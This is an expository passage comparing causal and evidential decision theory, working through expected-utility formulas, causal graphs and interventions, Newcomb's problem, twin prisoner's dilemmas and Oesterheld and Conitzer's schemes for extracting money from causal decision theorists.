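# Causal and evidential decision theory: predictor problems, and whether conditional probabilities can do the work of causal models

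## What do causal and evidential decision theory tell an agent to do?

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are rival accounts of rational choice. On both accounts, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The two theories differ on which probabilities to use. EDT uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act, so anything the act is evidence for counts toward its expected utility. CDT uses probabilities that reflect only what the act would cause.

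The two theories agree on most ordinary decisions. Studying is evidence that a student will pass an exam because studying helps the student pass. The theories conflict when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a predictor has already set the payoffs based on a forecast of the agent's choice. In the smoking lesion problem, an inherited condition causes both smoking and cancer.

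The debate over such cases has since widened to include which tools decision theory should use. Many causal theorists now work with causal models, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Some evidential theorists answer that conditional probabilities can do the same work if the agent conditions on the right things. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) describes this strategy as a way for sophisticated versions of EDT to emulate CDT.

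### Expected utility and conditional probability

The utility of an outcome, U(o), is a number that measures how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The probabilities are the agent's degrees of belief.

The probabilities of an act's outcomes have to depend on the act in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, and concludes that she should not study. Her mistake is to ignore the effect of studying on her chance of passing. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a similar case with numbers. Passing after study has utility 1, failing after study −8, passing without study 5 and failing without study −2.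 The student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

The figures of 90% and 20% are conditional probabilities. The probability of a state S conditional on an act A is the ratio

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A),

and it has a value only when P(A) is above zero. Conditioning on A means moving from P(S) to P(S | A): the agent discards every possibility in which A is false and rescales the remaining ones so that they again add up to 1.

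### The evidential rule

EDT puts these conditional probabilities straight into the average. For an act a,

EU(a) = Σ_o P(o | a) U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. An agent can apply the rule by listing what might happen, judging how likely each item would be on learning that she performs the act, and adding up. The result measures how welcome the news of her own act would be.

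The rule is attractive partly because it contains no causal vocabulary. Philosophers still disagree about what causation is, but anyone who accepts the ratio above already understands every term in the rule. The rule does require the agent to assign a probability above zero to each act she is considering, because otherwise P(o | a) is undefined. Isaac Levi objected that an agent has no probabilities for her own acts while deliberating. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, replied that she may have them, though he added that causal theorists can do without them.

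### The causal rule

A conditional probability reflects any correlation, whatever its source. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. Heads on the next toss is now more probable, because the first result is evidence about the bias, but the first toss has no influence on the second. Causal theorists think an agent should ignore such correlations when deciding what to do, and they have several ways of removing them from the calculation.

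David Lewis and Brian Skyrms did it by averaging over causal hypotheses. Let K stand for a complete hypothesis about the matters that the agent cannot influence and that bear on what her acts would lead to. For Lewis, K is a maximally specific proposition about how the things she cares about depend causally on her present acts. For Skyrms, it is a full specification of the factors outside her influence. Either way, the agent works out the expected utility of the act under each hypothesis and then averages the results:

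EU(a) = Σ_K P(K) Σ_o P(o | a, K) U(o).

The important term is P(K), the probability of the hypothesis before the agent takes her own act into account. By the ordinary rules of probability, the evidential formula can take almost the same shape:

EU(a) = Σ_K P(K | a) Σ_o P(o | a, K) U(o).

The two theories differ only in the weight they give each hypothesis K, which is P(K) for the causal theorist and P(K | a) for the evidential one. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) locates the disagreement in the same place, with a hidden state of the world as K. A causal theorist can argue that an act under her direct control should not change her beliefs about things the act does not affect. The evidential theorist replies that if people perform the act more often in some hidden states than in others, then performing it is evidence about the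 hidden state, and a reasonable person would not ignore that evidence. The two sides disagree about what an agent may treat as evidence while she is deciding, and neither is making an error in probability theory.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the causal rule differently. In Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, an act such as painting a wall red or raising taxes is an operation do(a), and the agent should maximise

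EU(a) = Σ_o P(o | do(a)) U(o).

Here P(o | do(a)) is the probability that o would come about if the agent were to make a happen. The formula is shorter than the one Lewis and Skyrms used, but applying it still requires computing P(o | do(a)), which is the hard part. Pearl's method for computing it relies on graphs.

### Bayesian networks and causal models

A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values of a set of variables. With three yes-or-no variables there are eight combinations, and with twenty there are more than a million, so a plain list soon becomes unmanageable. A Bayesian network stores the same information more compactly. It consists of a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows connect the variables and no path along the arrows ever returns to its starting point, together with a probability table for each variable. The variables with an arrow pointing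 directly into a given variable are its parents, and its table lists the probability of each of its values for every combination of the parents' values. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the joint distribution:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

Take three variables: the air pressure, the reading on a barometer and whether a storm follows. Draw one arrow from pressure to reading and another from pressure to storm. Pressure has no parents, and it is the only parent of the other two, so

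P(pressure, reading, storm) = P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(storm | pressure).

The missing arrow between reading and storm means that the reading doesn't help forecast the storm once the pressure is known. Pressure is said to "screen off" the reading from the storm. More generally, each variable in a Bayesian network is independent of every other variable that isn't downstream of it, given the values of its parents.

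The arrows in a Bayesian network don't have to run from cause to effect, as the forum post *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal* points out. With different probability tables, the chain from reading to pressure to storm encodes the same joint distribution as the earlier graph, even though the reading doesn't cause the storm.

A causal model is a Bayesian network with the further claim that each variable's parents are its direct causes. Each table then describes a mechanism that produces the variable's value from the values of its parents. According to the lecture slides of Saarland University's *Mathematics of Biological Networks* (2014), the tables have the same form as in any Bayesian network, and only the interpretation of the arrows differs. The causal claim matters when someone sets a variable from outside, because this replaces the mechanism that normally determines that variable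 and leaves all the others unchanged.

In the formula, intervening therefore means deleting one factor. If someone forces the barometer needle to "low", the reading no longer depends on the pressure, and P(reading | pressure) drops out of the product:

P(pressure, storm | do(reading = low)) = P(pressure) × P(storm | pressure).

On the graph, the same operation removes every arrow that points into the reading. It would keep any arrows that leave the reading, because a variable set from outside still has its usual effects, but this graph has no such arrows.

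### The barometer and the storm

Pearl lists several absurdities that follow from using P(o | a) where P(o | do(a)) belongs. One is that people would tamper with barometers to prevent storms. To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that the pressure is low on 25% of days and normal on the rest. The barometer reads "low" on 90% of low-pressure days and, through error, on 10% of normal days. Otherwise it reads "high". A storm follows on 60% of low-pressure days and on 20% of normal ones. The table gives the joint distribution when everyone leaves the barometer alone, and then the distribution after someone forces the needle to "low".

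| Pressure | Reading | Storm | Barometer left alone | Needle forced to "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | yes | 0.135 | 0.15 |
| low | low | no | 0.090 | 0.10 |
| low | high | yes | 0.015 | 0 |
| low | high | no | 0.010 | 0 |
| normal | low | yes | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| normal | low | no | 0.060 | 0.60 |
| normal | high | yes | 0.135 | 0 |
| normal | high | no | 0.540 | 0 |

Consider first someone who looks at the barometer and sees "low". She keeps the rows of the untouched barometer in which the reading is low, and these add up to 0.30. The ones with a storm add up to 0.15. Hence

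P(storm | reading = low) = 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50.

Now consider someone who pushes the needle to "low" with a finger. The last column applies, and its storm rows give

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30.

That is also the probability of a storm on a day about which one knows nothing. The two answers differ because the observer can infer something about the pressure from a low reading, since three quarters of the days with a low reading are low-pressure days, compared with one quarter of all days. The person with her finger on the needle can't make that inference, because the needle would read "low" whatever the pressure was. Averaging over causal hypotheses gives the same figure as hers. If K is the pressure and the weights are its unconditional probabilities, the chance of a storm is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.30.

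Suppose next that the owner of the barometer has to fix the needle in one position. A storm has utility −100, and fixing the needle at "high" takes extra effort, which has utility −1. On the untouched barometer, P(storm | reading = high) is 0.15 / 0.70, or about 0.21, and P(storm | reading = low) is 0.50. If the owner uses these conditional probabilities, "low" has an expected utility of −50 and "high" about −22, so she fixes the needle at "high" to prevent the storm. If she uses the do-probabilities, the chance of a storm is 0.30 in either case and the expected utilities are −30 for "low" and −31 for "high", so she chooses "low".

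Evidential theorists do not have to accept the foolish choice. The column for the untouched barometer describes readings that nobody has interfered with, but the owner knows that she fixed the needle herself as well as that it reads "high". If she conditions on everything she knows, the correlation with the weather may well disappear. Much of the dispute between causal and evidential theorists is about whether this kind of reply is always available and whether it tacitly relies on causal knowledge.

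The example also shows why a joint distribution alone cannot supply the do-probability. The chain from reading to pressure to storm fits the untouched column perfectly. If its arrows are read causally, the reading has no parents, so an intervention deletes only the factor P(reading), and the reading keeps its supposed influence on the pressure. The probability of a storm after forcing the needle to "low" is then 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.50. The two causal models give the same probabilities for every possible observation of an untouched barometer but different probabilities of a storm when someone forces the needle. Everitt and colleagues note that the do-operator is defined only for a distribution that comes with a causal graph.

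More realistic cases have the same structure, such as the kidney stone example in Gutmann's (2025) lecture slides for a University of Edinburgh course. Doctors choose a treatment based on the size of the stone, which also affects how well the patient does. Stone size is therefore a confounder, a common cause that correlates the treatment with the result beyond any effect the treatment has. Intervening on the treatment removes the influence of stone size on which treatment is given, so any remaining correlation between treatment and result is due to the treatment's effect.

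### Where the theories came from

Richard Jeffrey developed EDT in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). CDT began with a 1972 letter in which Robert Stalnaker suggested to Lewis that an agent should use the probabilities of "if I did this, that would happen" statements instead of conditional probabilities. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a developed version of the idea in 1978, and Skyrms published his own version in 1980. Lewis followed with *Causal decision theory* (1981), where he suggested that the existing versions had more in common than was apparent. Joyce gave the theory a general formal foundation in 1999.

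These versions are closely related but not equivalent. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a bet on a coin flip that costs $100 and pays $1 if the agent wins. Gibbard and Harper's formula requires a fact about how the coin would land if she bet. If there is no such fact, "she would win" and "she would lose" both have probability zero, so the bet has an expected utility of zero and she may take it. Lewis's version avoids this problem because it requires only a fact about the chances. Gallow proves that, under a few further assumptions, the formulas agree when there is a fact about what each act would lead to.

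Interventionist CDT, the version that uses causal graphs, goes back to 1994, when Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* that much of the dispute between causal and evidential theorists was misplaced. In their view, the two camps differ over whether to condition on an event E or on a separate event I, which is an action to bring E about. As Stern summarises their position in *Decision and Intervention* (2019), the single rule of maximising conditional expected utility gives the causal theorist's advice to an agent who represents herself as intervening and the evidential theorist's advice to one who does not.

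That proposal treats an intervention as something that can have a probability, which differs from deleting a factor. Vassend, following Christopher Hitchcock, points out that do(a) is not an event in the original distribution, so the bar in P(o | do(a)) is misleading. The distinction matters when the agent is unsure which causal model is true. Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, gives an example based on an observation of Stern's. An agent gives two hypotheses a probability of 0.5 each. On the first, she has a 0.9 chance of intervening in a certain way and a 0.9 chance of a good outcome; on the second, both chances are 0.1. Under each hypothesis, the intervention makes no difference to the outcome. But intervening is evidence for the first hypothesis and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of the good outcome conditional on the intervention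 is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.5 beforehand. An agent who simply conditioned on her interventions would again be acting on a correlation that is not causal.

Stern's remedy combines the two forms of the causal rule. Each K is now a causal model, and the agent computes

EU(a) = Σ_K P(K) Σ_o P(o | do(a), K) U(o).

With the unconditional weights restored, the good outcome has probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whatever she does. Schwarz would also drop the do-operator. He argues that if the hypotheses are detailed enough to settle the matters outside the agent's control, weighting them by P(K) already removes the spurious correlations, so ordinary conditioning within each hypothesis is enough.

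## Why does causal decision theory take both boxes, and is that a failure?

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The day before, a predictor studied her and guessed what she would do. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box, and left that box empty if it expected her to two-box. She knows all this, and that the predictor is usually right.

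| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### The two calculations

Suppose that utility equals dollars and that the predictor is right with probability p whichever choice the agent makes. An agent who follows EDT treats her choice as evidence about the prediction, so she gets

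EU(one box) = p × 1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p.

One-boxing has the higher value when 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. At 51% the values are $510,000 and $491,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing even when the predictor is barely better than a coin flip. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis states the condition without assuming that the predictor is equally accurate for both choices. The probability of the million given one-boxing must exceed its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the thousand to the million.

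An agent who follows CDT uses the same unconditional probability q that the opaque box is full for both options, because her choice has no effect on what is in it:

EU(one box) = 1,000,000q

EU(both boxes) = 1,000,000q + 1,000.

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more whatever q is, and the predictor's accuracy does not enter the calculation. In a causal model of the problem, the agent's character on the previous day is a parent of both the prediction and the choice. Intervening on the choice cuts the arrow from character to choice and leaves the prediction unchanged.

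The same conclusion follows from dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer an option that does better in every possible state. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty. But the student in the previous section also used dominance to talk herself out of studying, so the principle needs a restriction. Causal theorists apply it only to states that the act does not influence, which rules out the student's reasoning but allows the two-boxer's. An evidential theorist can restrict it to states whose probability does not change given the act, which rules out both. Dominance therefore explains why CDT takes both boxes, but it is not a reason to two-box for someone who doubts that causal influence is the right restriction.

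Some people think a perfect predictor changes matters, because the choice then seems to be between a million and a thousand. Causal theorists reply that although one-boxing is then certain to yield the million, the agent would still have done better by taking both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this reply and credits it to Howard Sobel.

Philosophers remain divided. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* from 2020, 39.0% of the 1,071 respondents to this question accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31.2% favoured one box, and 30.8% gave some other answer (a few gave more than one). Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. These figures are not evidence for either answer.

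### Twins and tokens

The same conflict arises without a predictor, between two ordinary players. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are psychological twins who know that they think alike. One twin's cooperation is then good evidence that the other will cooperate, although it does not cause the other to cooperate. EDT recommends cooperating if the resemblance is close enough, and CDT recommends defecting.

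Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a concrete version of the dilemma in his 2014 post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*. In his "token trade", two players sit in separate rooms, one red and one green. The player in the red room starts with a green token, and the player in the green room starts with a red one. Each player can cash in a token that matches her room for $200 or one that doesn't for $100. Each decides alone whether to keep her token or have the host give it to the other player.

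| | Other player gives | Other player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Give | $200 | $0 |
| Keep | $300 | $100 |

The table lists what one player receives. If q is now the probability that the other player gives, then under CDT giving is worth 200q and keeping is worth 300q + 100(1 − q), or 200q + 100. Keeping is $100 better for every q. Soares does not object much to this when the players are strangers. He agrees that anyone facing an opponent who follows CDT should keep her token, because the opponent will certainly not give.

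Soares's objection concerns the "mirror token trade", in which the host first clones the player and then has the two copies trade. Since copies in rooms of different colours might behave differently, he suggests imagining a deterministic, colour-blind computer program that plays against a copy of itself. The copies must then either both give their tokens and receive $200 each, or both keep them and receive $100 each. The CDT calculation holds for every q, so it is unchanged, and both copies keep their tokens.

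The case for cooperating does not require a perfect copy. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when one player defects on the other. They think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who will make the same choice 90% of the time. On the evidential calculation, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The break-even point is a 75% chance of a match, both for these payoffs and for the token trade. This is far higher than the 50.05% in Newcomb's problem, where the gain from taking both boxes is tiny compared with the prize.

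Soares argues that CDT's error is in how it evaluates an option. The agent asks what would happen if a fixed instruction, such as "always give", replaced her own decision procedure and nothing else changed, so she assumes the other copy is as likely to give as before. But both choices come from the same reasoning, so one copy cannot give while the other keeps. In Soares's terms, the choices are logically but not causally connected, and CDT wrongly treats whatever the act does not cause as independent of it. His second post, *An introduction to Newcomblike problems*, extends the diagnosis to the opaque box. Newcomb's problem has the same causal graph as the mirror trade, with the predictor in place of the other copy.

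A follower of CDT can be certain that the copies will match and still treat their choices as independent when she compares her options. CDT allows her to give probability zero to the case in which she gives and the other copy keeps. But when she compares giving with keeping, she weighs the other copy's possible choices by their unconditional probabilities. If she expects both copies to keep, she values giving at $0, the payoff for giving to a copy that keeps, even though she knows this outcome can't happen. Her beliefs about the game are all true, so Soares's complaint has to be about the supposition she uses to compare her options.

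A variant with two copies of a deterministic program makes the complaint sharper. Each copy receives the same inputs, cares only about its own money, and can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000. The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with the other copy's gift in place of the opaque box. CDT recommends taking the thousand. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the other copy will send the million, CDT values sending at $10,000 and taking at $11,000. But the agent knows that if it sends a million it will receive a million, so it should not expect only $10,000 after learning that it has sent the money. The case has no predictor who rewards a particular kind of reasoning. A causal theorist can still say that the other copy will either send the million or not, and that the agent gains $1,000 by taking it in either case, even though the two programs cannot choose differently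 unless one malfunctions.

### How common are such problems?

Few people will ever meet a perfect copy. In a third post, *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, Soares argues that perfect prediction only makes the difficulty easier to see. People form quick first impressions, notice facial expressions that others cannot control, and learn how their friends and colleagues make decisions. They use this information to choose whom to hire or trust. Whenever others learn about a person's coming choice in these ways and act on what they learn, that person faces something like Newcomb's problem.

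His worked example is a job interview. A candidate who comes across as confident will get the job, worth $100,000, whether she then acts boldly or timidly. If she comes across as shy, she won't get it, and acting boldly will also get her laughed at, which costs $10. Once the interview is under way, timidity seems safer, since it does as well as boldness if she has come across as confident and $10 better if she has come across as shy. But candidates who know they will be timid look shy from the start, and those who know they will be bold look confident. A candidate who knows she will follow the reasoning for timidity therefore saves $10 but doesn't get the job.

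The example shows that a rough correlation is enough to separate the two theories, but it does not show that they conflict in most dealings between people. The leaked information has to concern the particular choice and change the payoffs by more than the temptation is worth. Soares grants that in many everyday cases the effect on the payoffs is too small to matter, and that reputation and a sense of honour often lead people to cooperate anyway. In repeated dealings, reputation gives a causal agent an ordinary reason to be trustworthy, because her conduct today affects how others will treat her tomorrow. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 collection on the subject, Spencer is more cautious and says only that realistic cases "might arise" in monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas. How often such cases occur affects how much the dispute matters in practice, though a theory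 of rational choice should give the right answer in rare cases too.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The best-known argument against two-boxing is that two-boxers end up with less money. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a version from Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. With its final step written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers receive more on average than two-boxers.
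2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Therefore, one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. Therefore, CDT commits anyone facing the problem to the foreseeably worse option.
5. It is irrational to take an option that everyone knows to be worse, so CDT gives bad advice.

With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the averages in the first premise are $990,000 for people who take one box and $11,000 for people who take both. Causal theorists agree that these figures are correct and that anyone can work them out beforehand. They object to the third step, which moves from the average winnings of two groups of people to the merits of one person's two options.

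By the time anyone chooses, the predictor has acted and the opaque box is either full or empty. The predictor responded to what the agent was like the day before, and above all to her disposition to take one box or two. Nothing she does now can alter that response. People with a one-boxing disposition therefore usually find a full box in front of them, and people with a two-boxing disposition usually find an empty one. When the predictor is right, the results are these:

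| | Received | Would have received by choosing otherwise, with the same boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $0 |

The one-boxer and the two-boxer would each get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one. The one-boxer is richer because she had a better pair of options, though she took the worse of the two. In Gallow's dialogue *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer, Chloe, puts this point to a one-boxer, Erica. Erica agrees that she would have had another $1,000 if she had taken both boxes, but still thinks she chose correctly.

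Lewis answers the taunt in the same way. He says two-boxers never had a choice about getting a million, because there was no million in the box when they chose. He quotes Gibbard and Harper's conclusion that someone good at predicting behaviour can reward irrationality. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" it, to avoid suggesting that the irrational act causes the reward.

Lewis did not think this reply should convert a one-boxer. He had hoped to show that everyone must admit that a predictor could enrich the irrational, but he found that an evidential theorist need not admit it. A predictor might announce that he will leave a million for whoever he expects to make the choice that is irrational by the standards of EDT. If that choice is one-boxing, then the million goes with one-boxing, which makes one-boxing rational under EDT. If it is two-boxing, then two-boxing becomes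 rational for the same reason. No predictor can carry out this policy, so followers of EDT can never expect, when they choose, that the choice they consider irrational will be the richly rewarded one. Lewis called the result a standoff, since evidential theorists can consistently go on treating wealth as a sign of rationality and causal theorists can consistently go on denying that it is one.

*An introduction to Newcomblike problems* disputes the claim that Newcomb's problem is unfair by comparing it with a game that is. Each player submits a program that will press either a green button or a blue one. The host checks which button your program will press and gives $10 to everyone whose program presses the other. You cannot win whatever you submit, because the rule singles you out. Soares argues that the predictor in Newcomb's problem does not target any person or theory. It withholds the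 million from people who take two boxes, so anyone can win by taking one.

This answers the complaint that the predictor is picking on causal theorists, since he would treat any other two-boxer the same way, but it does not answer the main causalist reply. "Anyone can win by taking one box" is true in the sense that people who take one box usually win. But it can also mean that taking one box would get anyone a million, which is false of a two-boxer facing an empty box. The argument from wealth depends on this second sense, and the two sides disagree about whether that sense is the relevant one.

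There is a further difficulty for evidential theorists who rely on the argument, because EDT does not always come out richer. Weatherson describes a game between a Chooser and a Demon who is an excellent predictor. A fair coin lands, and only the Chooser sees it. She then announces "Up" or "Down". The Demon, who has already predicted her plan for each result of the coin, hears the announcement and guesses how the coin fell. The Chooser's payoffs are:

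| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, any sensible Chooser says "Up". On tails, EDT and CDT disagree. If the Demon has predicted that she always says "Up", the announcement gives him no information and he guesses at random, so "Up" is worth 34 on average. If he has predicted "Down" on tails, then saying "Down" reveals how the coin landed and earns her 44. A follower of EDT assumes that the prediction matches her choice, compares 34 with 44, and says "Down". She receives 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. A follower of the version of CDT that Gallow defends also considers the cases in which the prediction is wrong, and says "Up". The Demon then has to guess at random on both results, and she averages 127, mostly because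 she occasionally receives 400.

Weatherson does not take this game to refute EDT, although the argument from wealth implies that it does. He thinks that argument proves too much, since for nearly any two theories there is some problem in which one foreseeably earns more than the other. He also points out that the 400 is irrelevant to what to do when the coin shows tails, the only case where the theories differ. If that payoff were below 60, EDT would earn more, although neither theory's advice would change. The result depends on the version of CDT, since some versions agree with EDT about what to say on tails.

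The same problem arises more simply when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor put in the million only if he expected the agent to leave the thousand even after seeing the million. People who would leave the thousand usually end up richer than people who would take it. But once the agent sees the million, her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there, so under EDT, as under CDT, she should take both boxes. Anyone who thinks the rational choice is always the one made by people who end up rich has to reject both theories.

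### Which charges can a causal theorist accept?

Critics use these cases to make three separate objections to CDT: that its followers end up poorer, that they would bind themselves in advance to act against it, and that it misdescribes what depends on a choice.

Most causal theorists accept that they end up poorer than one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. They attribute this to what the predictor rewards, and think it would count against two-boxing only if one-boxing would have made them richer.

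They can also accept that they would commit to one-boxing in advance if they could. Suppose an agent learns of the game before the predictor examines her and can make an unbreakable commitment to one-box. CDT recommends the commitment because it would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the commitment raises her expected takings from $11,000 to $990,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a causal theorist can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, although one-boxing itself is irrational. An agent who arrives without the disposition may have prepared badly, but two-boxing is still rational in her position.

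CDT is harder to defend when an agent can commit in advance. Soares and Fallenstein consider a programmer who can rewrite an agent that is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. If she changes the agent after the copying, CDT recommends making it defect, and they agree that this is correct, since the change no longer affects the copy. If she is writing the code that both will run, she should make it cooperate. A CDT agent therefore wants to be a cooperator before the copying and a defector afterwards, although it has learned nothing new about the payoffs. *Newcomblike problems are the norm* concludes that a sufficiently intelligent artificial agent using CDT would modify itself to stop using it.

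Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmail case in which a researcher can perfectly predict an artificial agent. He considers releasing a computer virus that will cost them both at least $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, but he will release it only if he is quite sure the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying because $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher foresees this, so he releases the virus. He would never have threatened an agent he knew would refuse. But an evidential agent would also pay once the virus was out, for the same reason. The case is therefore an objection to choosing each act in light of what one already knows, which both theories do, and it gives no reason to prefer EDT.

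The charge a causal theorist has to reject is that CDT misdescribes what depends on a choice. If the contents of the box depend on the agent's choice in the sense that matters for deciding, then q should differ between the two options and the calculation is wrong. *An introduction to Newcomblike problems* asserts that they do depend on it, since the predictor would have acted differently had the agent run a procedure that takes one box. That statement is plausible, but it reasons from a supposed choice back to the earlier character that would have led to it, and then forward to the prediction. Lewis calls such statements "back-tracking" and says that he is persuaded only by the ordinary kind, which hold the past fixed. With the past held fixed, the agent would be $1,000 poorer if she took one box than if she took both.

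Causal theorists have a reason for this rule that does not depend on predictors, which is that it stops the barometer's owner from setting the needle to prevent storms. Critics need a rule that lets the agent reason from her choice to her copy's choice, but not from the needle to the weather. Soares and Fallenstein propose to respect logical connections as well as causal ones, but they acknowledge that no satisfactory theory of this kind existed when they wrote. They also question the causal theorist's starting point. Intervening on an act requires a graph in which the act is a single variable, whereas an accurate physical description of an agent would contain only its transistors or neurons, and CDT does not specify where to draw the boundary. If the boundary can move, causal theorists have some freedom to choose what the agent intervenes on, and some have used it to draw graphs on which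 CDT recommends taking one box.

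## Can a predictor exploit a causal agent, or an evidential one?

Causal theorists say the two-boxer ends up poor because of the options she had. They cannot say this of an agent who could have kept all her money by walking away, but who paid because she calculated that she should. Newcomb's problem is not such a case, because a causal agent who expects the opaque box to be empty will pay at most $1,000 to play, and so never expects to lose by playing.

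In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a problem in which a causal theorist loses money. Like Weatherson, they think it proves little that a theory's followers sometimes end up poorer than followers of a rival theory. Handing over money that one could have kept is harder to excuse, and it matters more in practice. A causal theorist can dismiss Newcomb's problem because she will almost certainly never face it, but if her theory makes her pay other people, they have a reason to put her in that position.

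### The two-box offer

A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted her choice and put $3 into each box that he expected her to leave. Both believe that his prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer knows the rules, cares only about her expected winnings, and has no way to randomise her choice that the seller can't foresee.

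| Seller's prediction | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| She buys box 1 | $0 | $3 |
| She buys box 2 | $3 | $0 |
| She buys neither | $3 | $3 |

If she buys a box, it holds $3 only when the seller was wrong, so it is worth 0.25 × 3 = $0.75 on average. The box costs $1, so her expected loss is $0.25. An agent who follows EDT uses these conditional probabilities, values either purchase at −$0.25, and declines.

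CDT uses the unconditional probability that each box is full. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be her probabilities that the seller expected her to buy box 1, box 2 or neither. From the table,

P(box 1 is full) = p₀ + p₂

P(box 2 is full) = p₀ + p₁.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two sums total 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, and at least one of them must be one half or more. The corresponding box has a causal expected utility of at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50, while declining is worth nothing, so under CDT she should buy a box whatever she believes about the prediction. She knows that at least one box holds $3, so she cannot consistently think that each is probably empty.

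Once she has paid, she updates on which box she took and now agrees with the seller that it is worth $0.75. She could have foreseen that she would regret the purchase.

Someone who knows that her opponent predicts her choice correctly three times out of four should decline to play if she can. That holds even if, as a causal theorist might say, the seller simply outguessed the buyer, as a good player of rock-paper-scissors outguesses a poor one.

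A much less accurate seller can still profit. If he is right 55% of the time, he can lower the prize to $2.10. One box then has a causal value of at least 0.5 × 2.10 − 1 = $0.05, and the buyer's expected loss is 1 − 0.45 × 2.10 = $0.055. In general, a seller with accuracy ½ + ε makes money on average with any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε), so any edge over a coin flip is enough. People are often predictable enough to give a seller that edge. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. A seller who can read a deterministic program's source code can predict it perfectly, and Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unsatisfactory to conclude that such a program could not follow CDT at all.

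### A certain loss

Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about which expectation counts, so they can dispute an expected loss, but a certain loss doesn't depend on any expectation. A Dutch book is a set of deals that an agent accepts one at a time and that together cost her money whatever happens.

To build one, Oesterheld and Conitzer add an extra deal before the sale. If the extra deal instead let the buyer return her box for a small fee once she regretted the purchase, a buyer who knew this was coming might not buy in the first place. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. He has not tried to predict her answer to this offer, and she cannot commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

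The buyer could turn down both offers and lose nothing. But she follows CDT and knows it, so on Monday she expects to buy a box the next day. Judging that purchase as an outsider would, she gives it a 25% chance of winning $3 and expects to lose $0.25. She therefore accepts a certain loss of $0.20 to avoid it.

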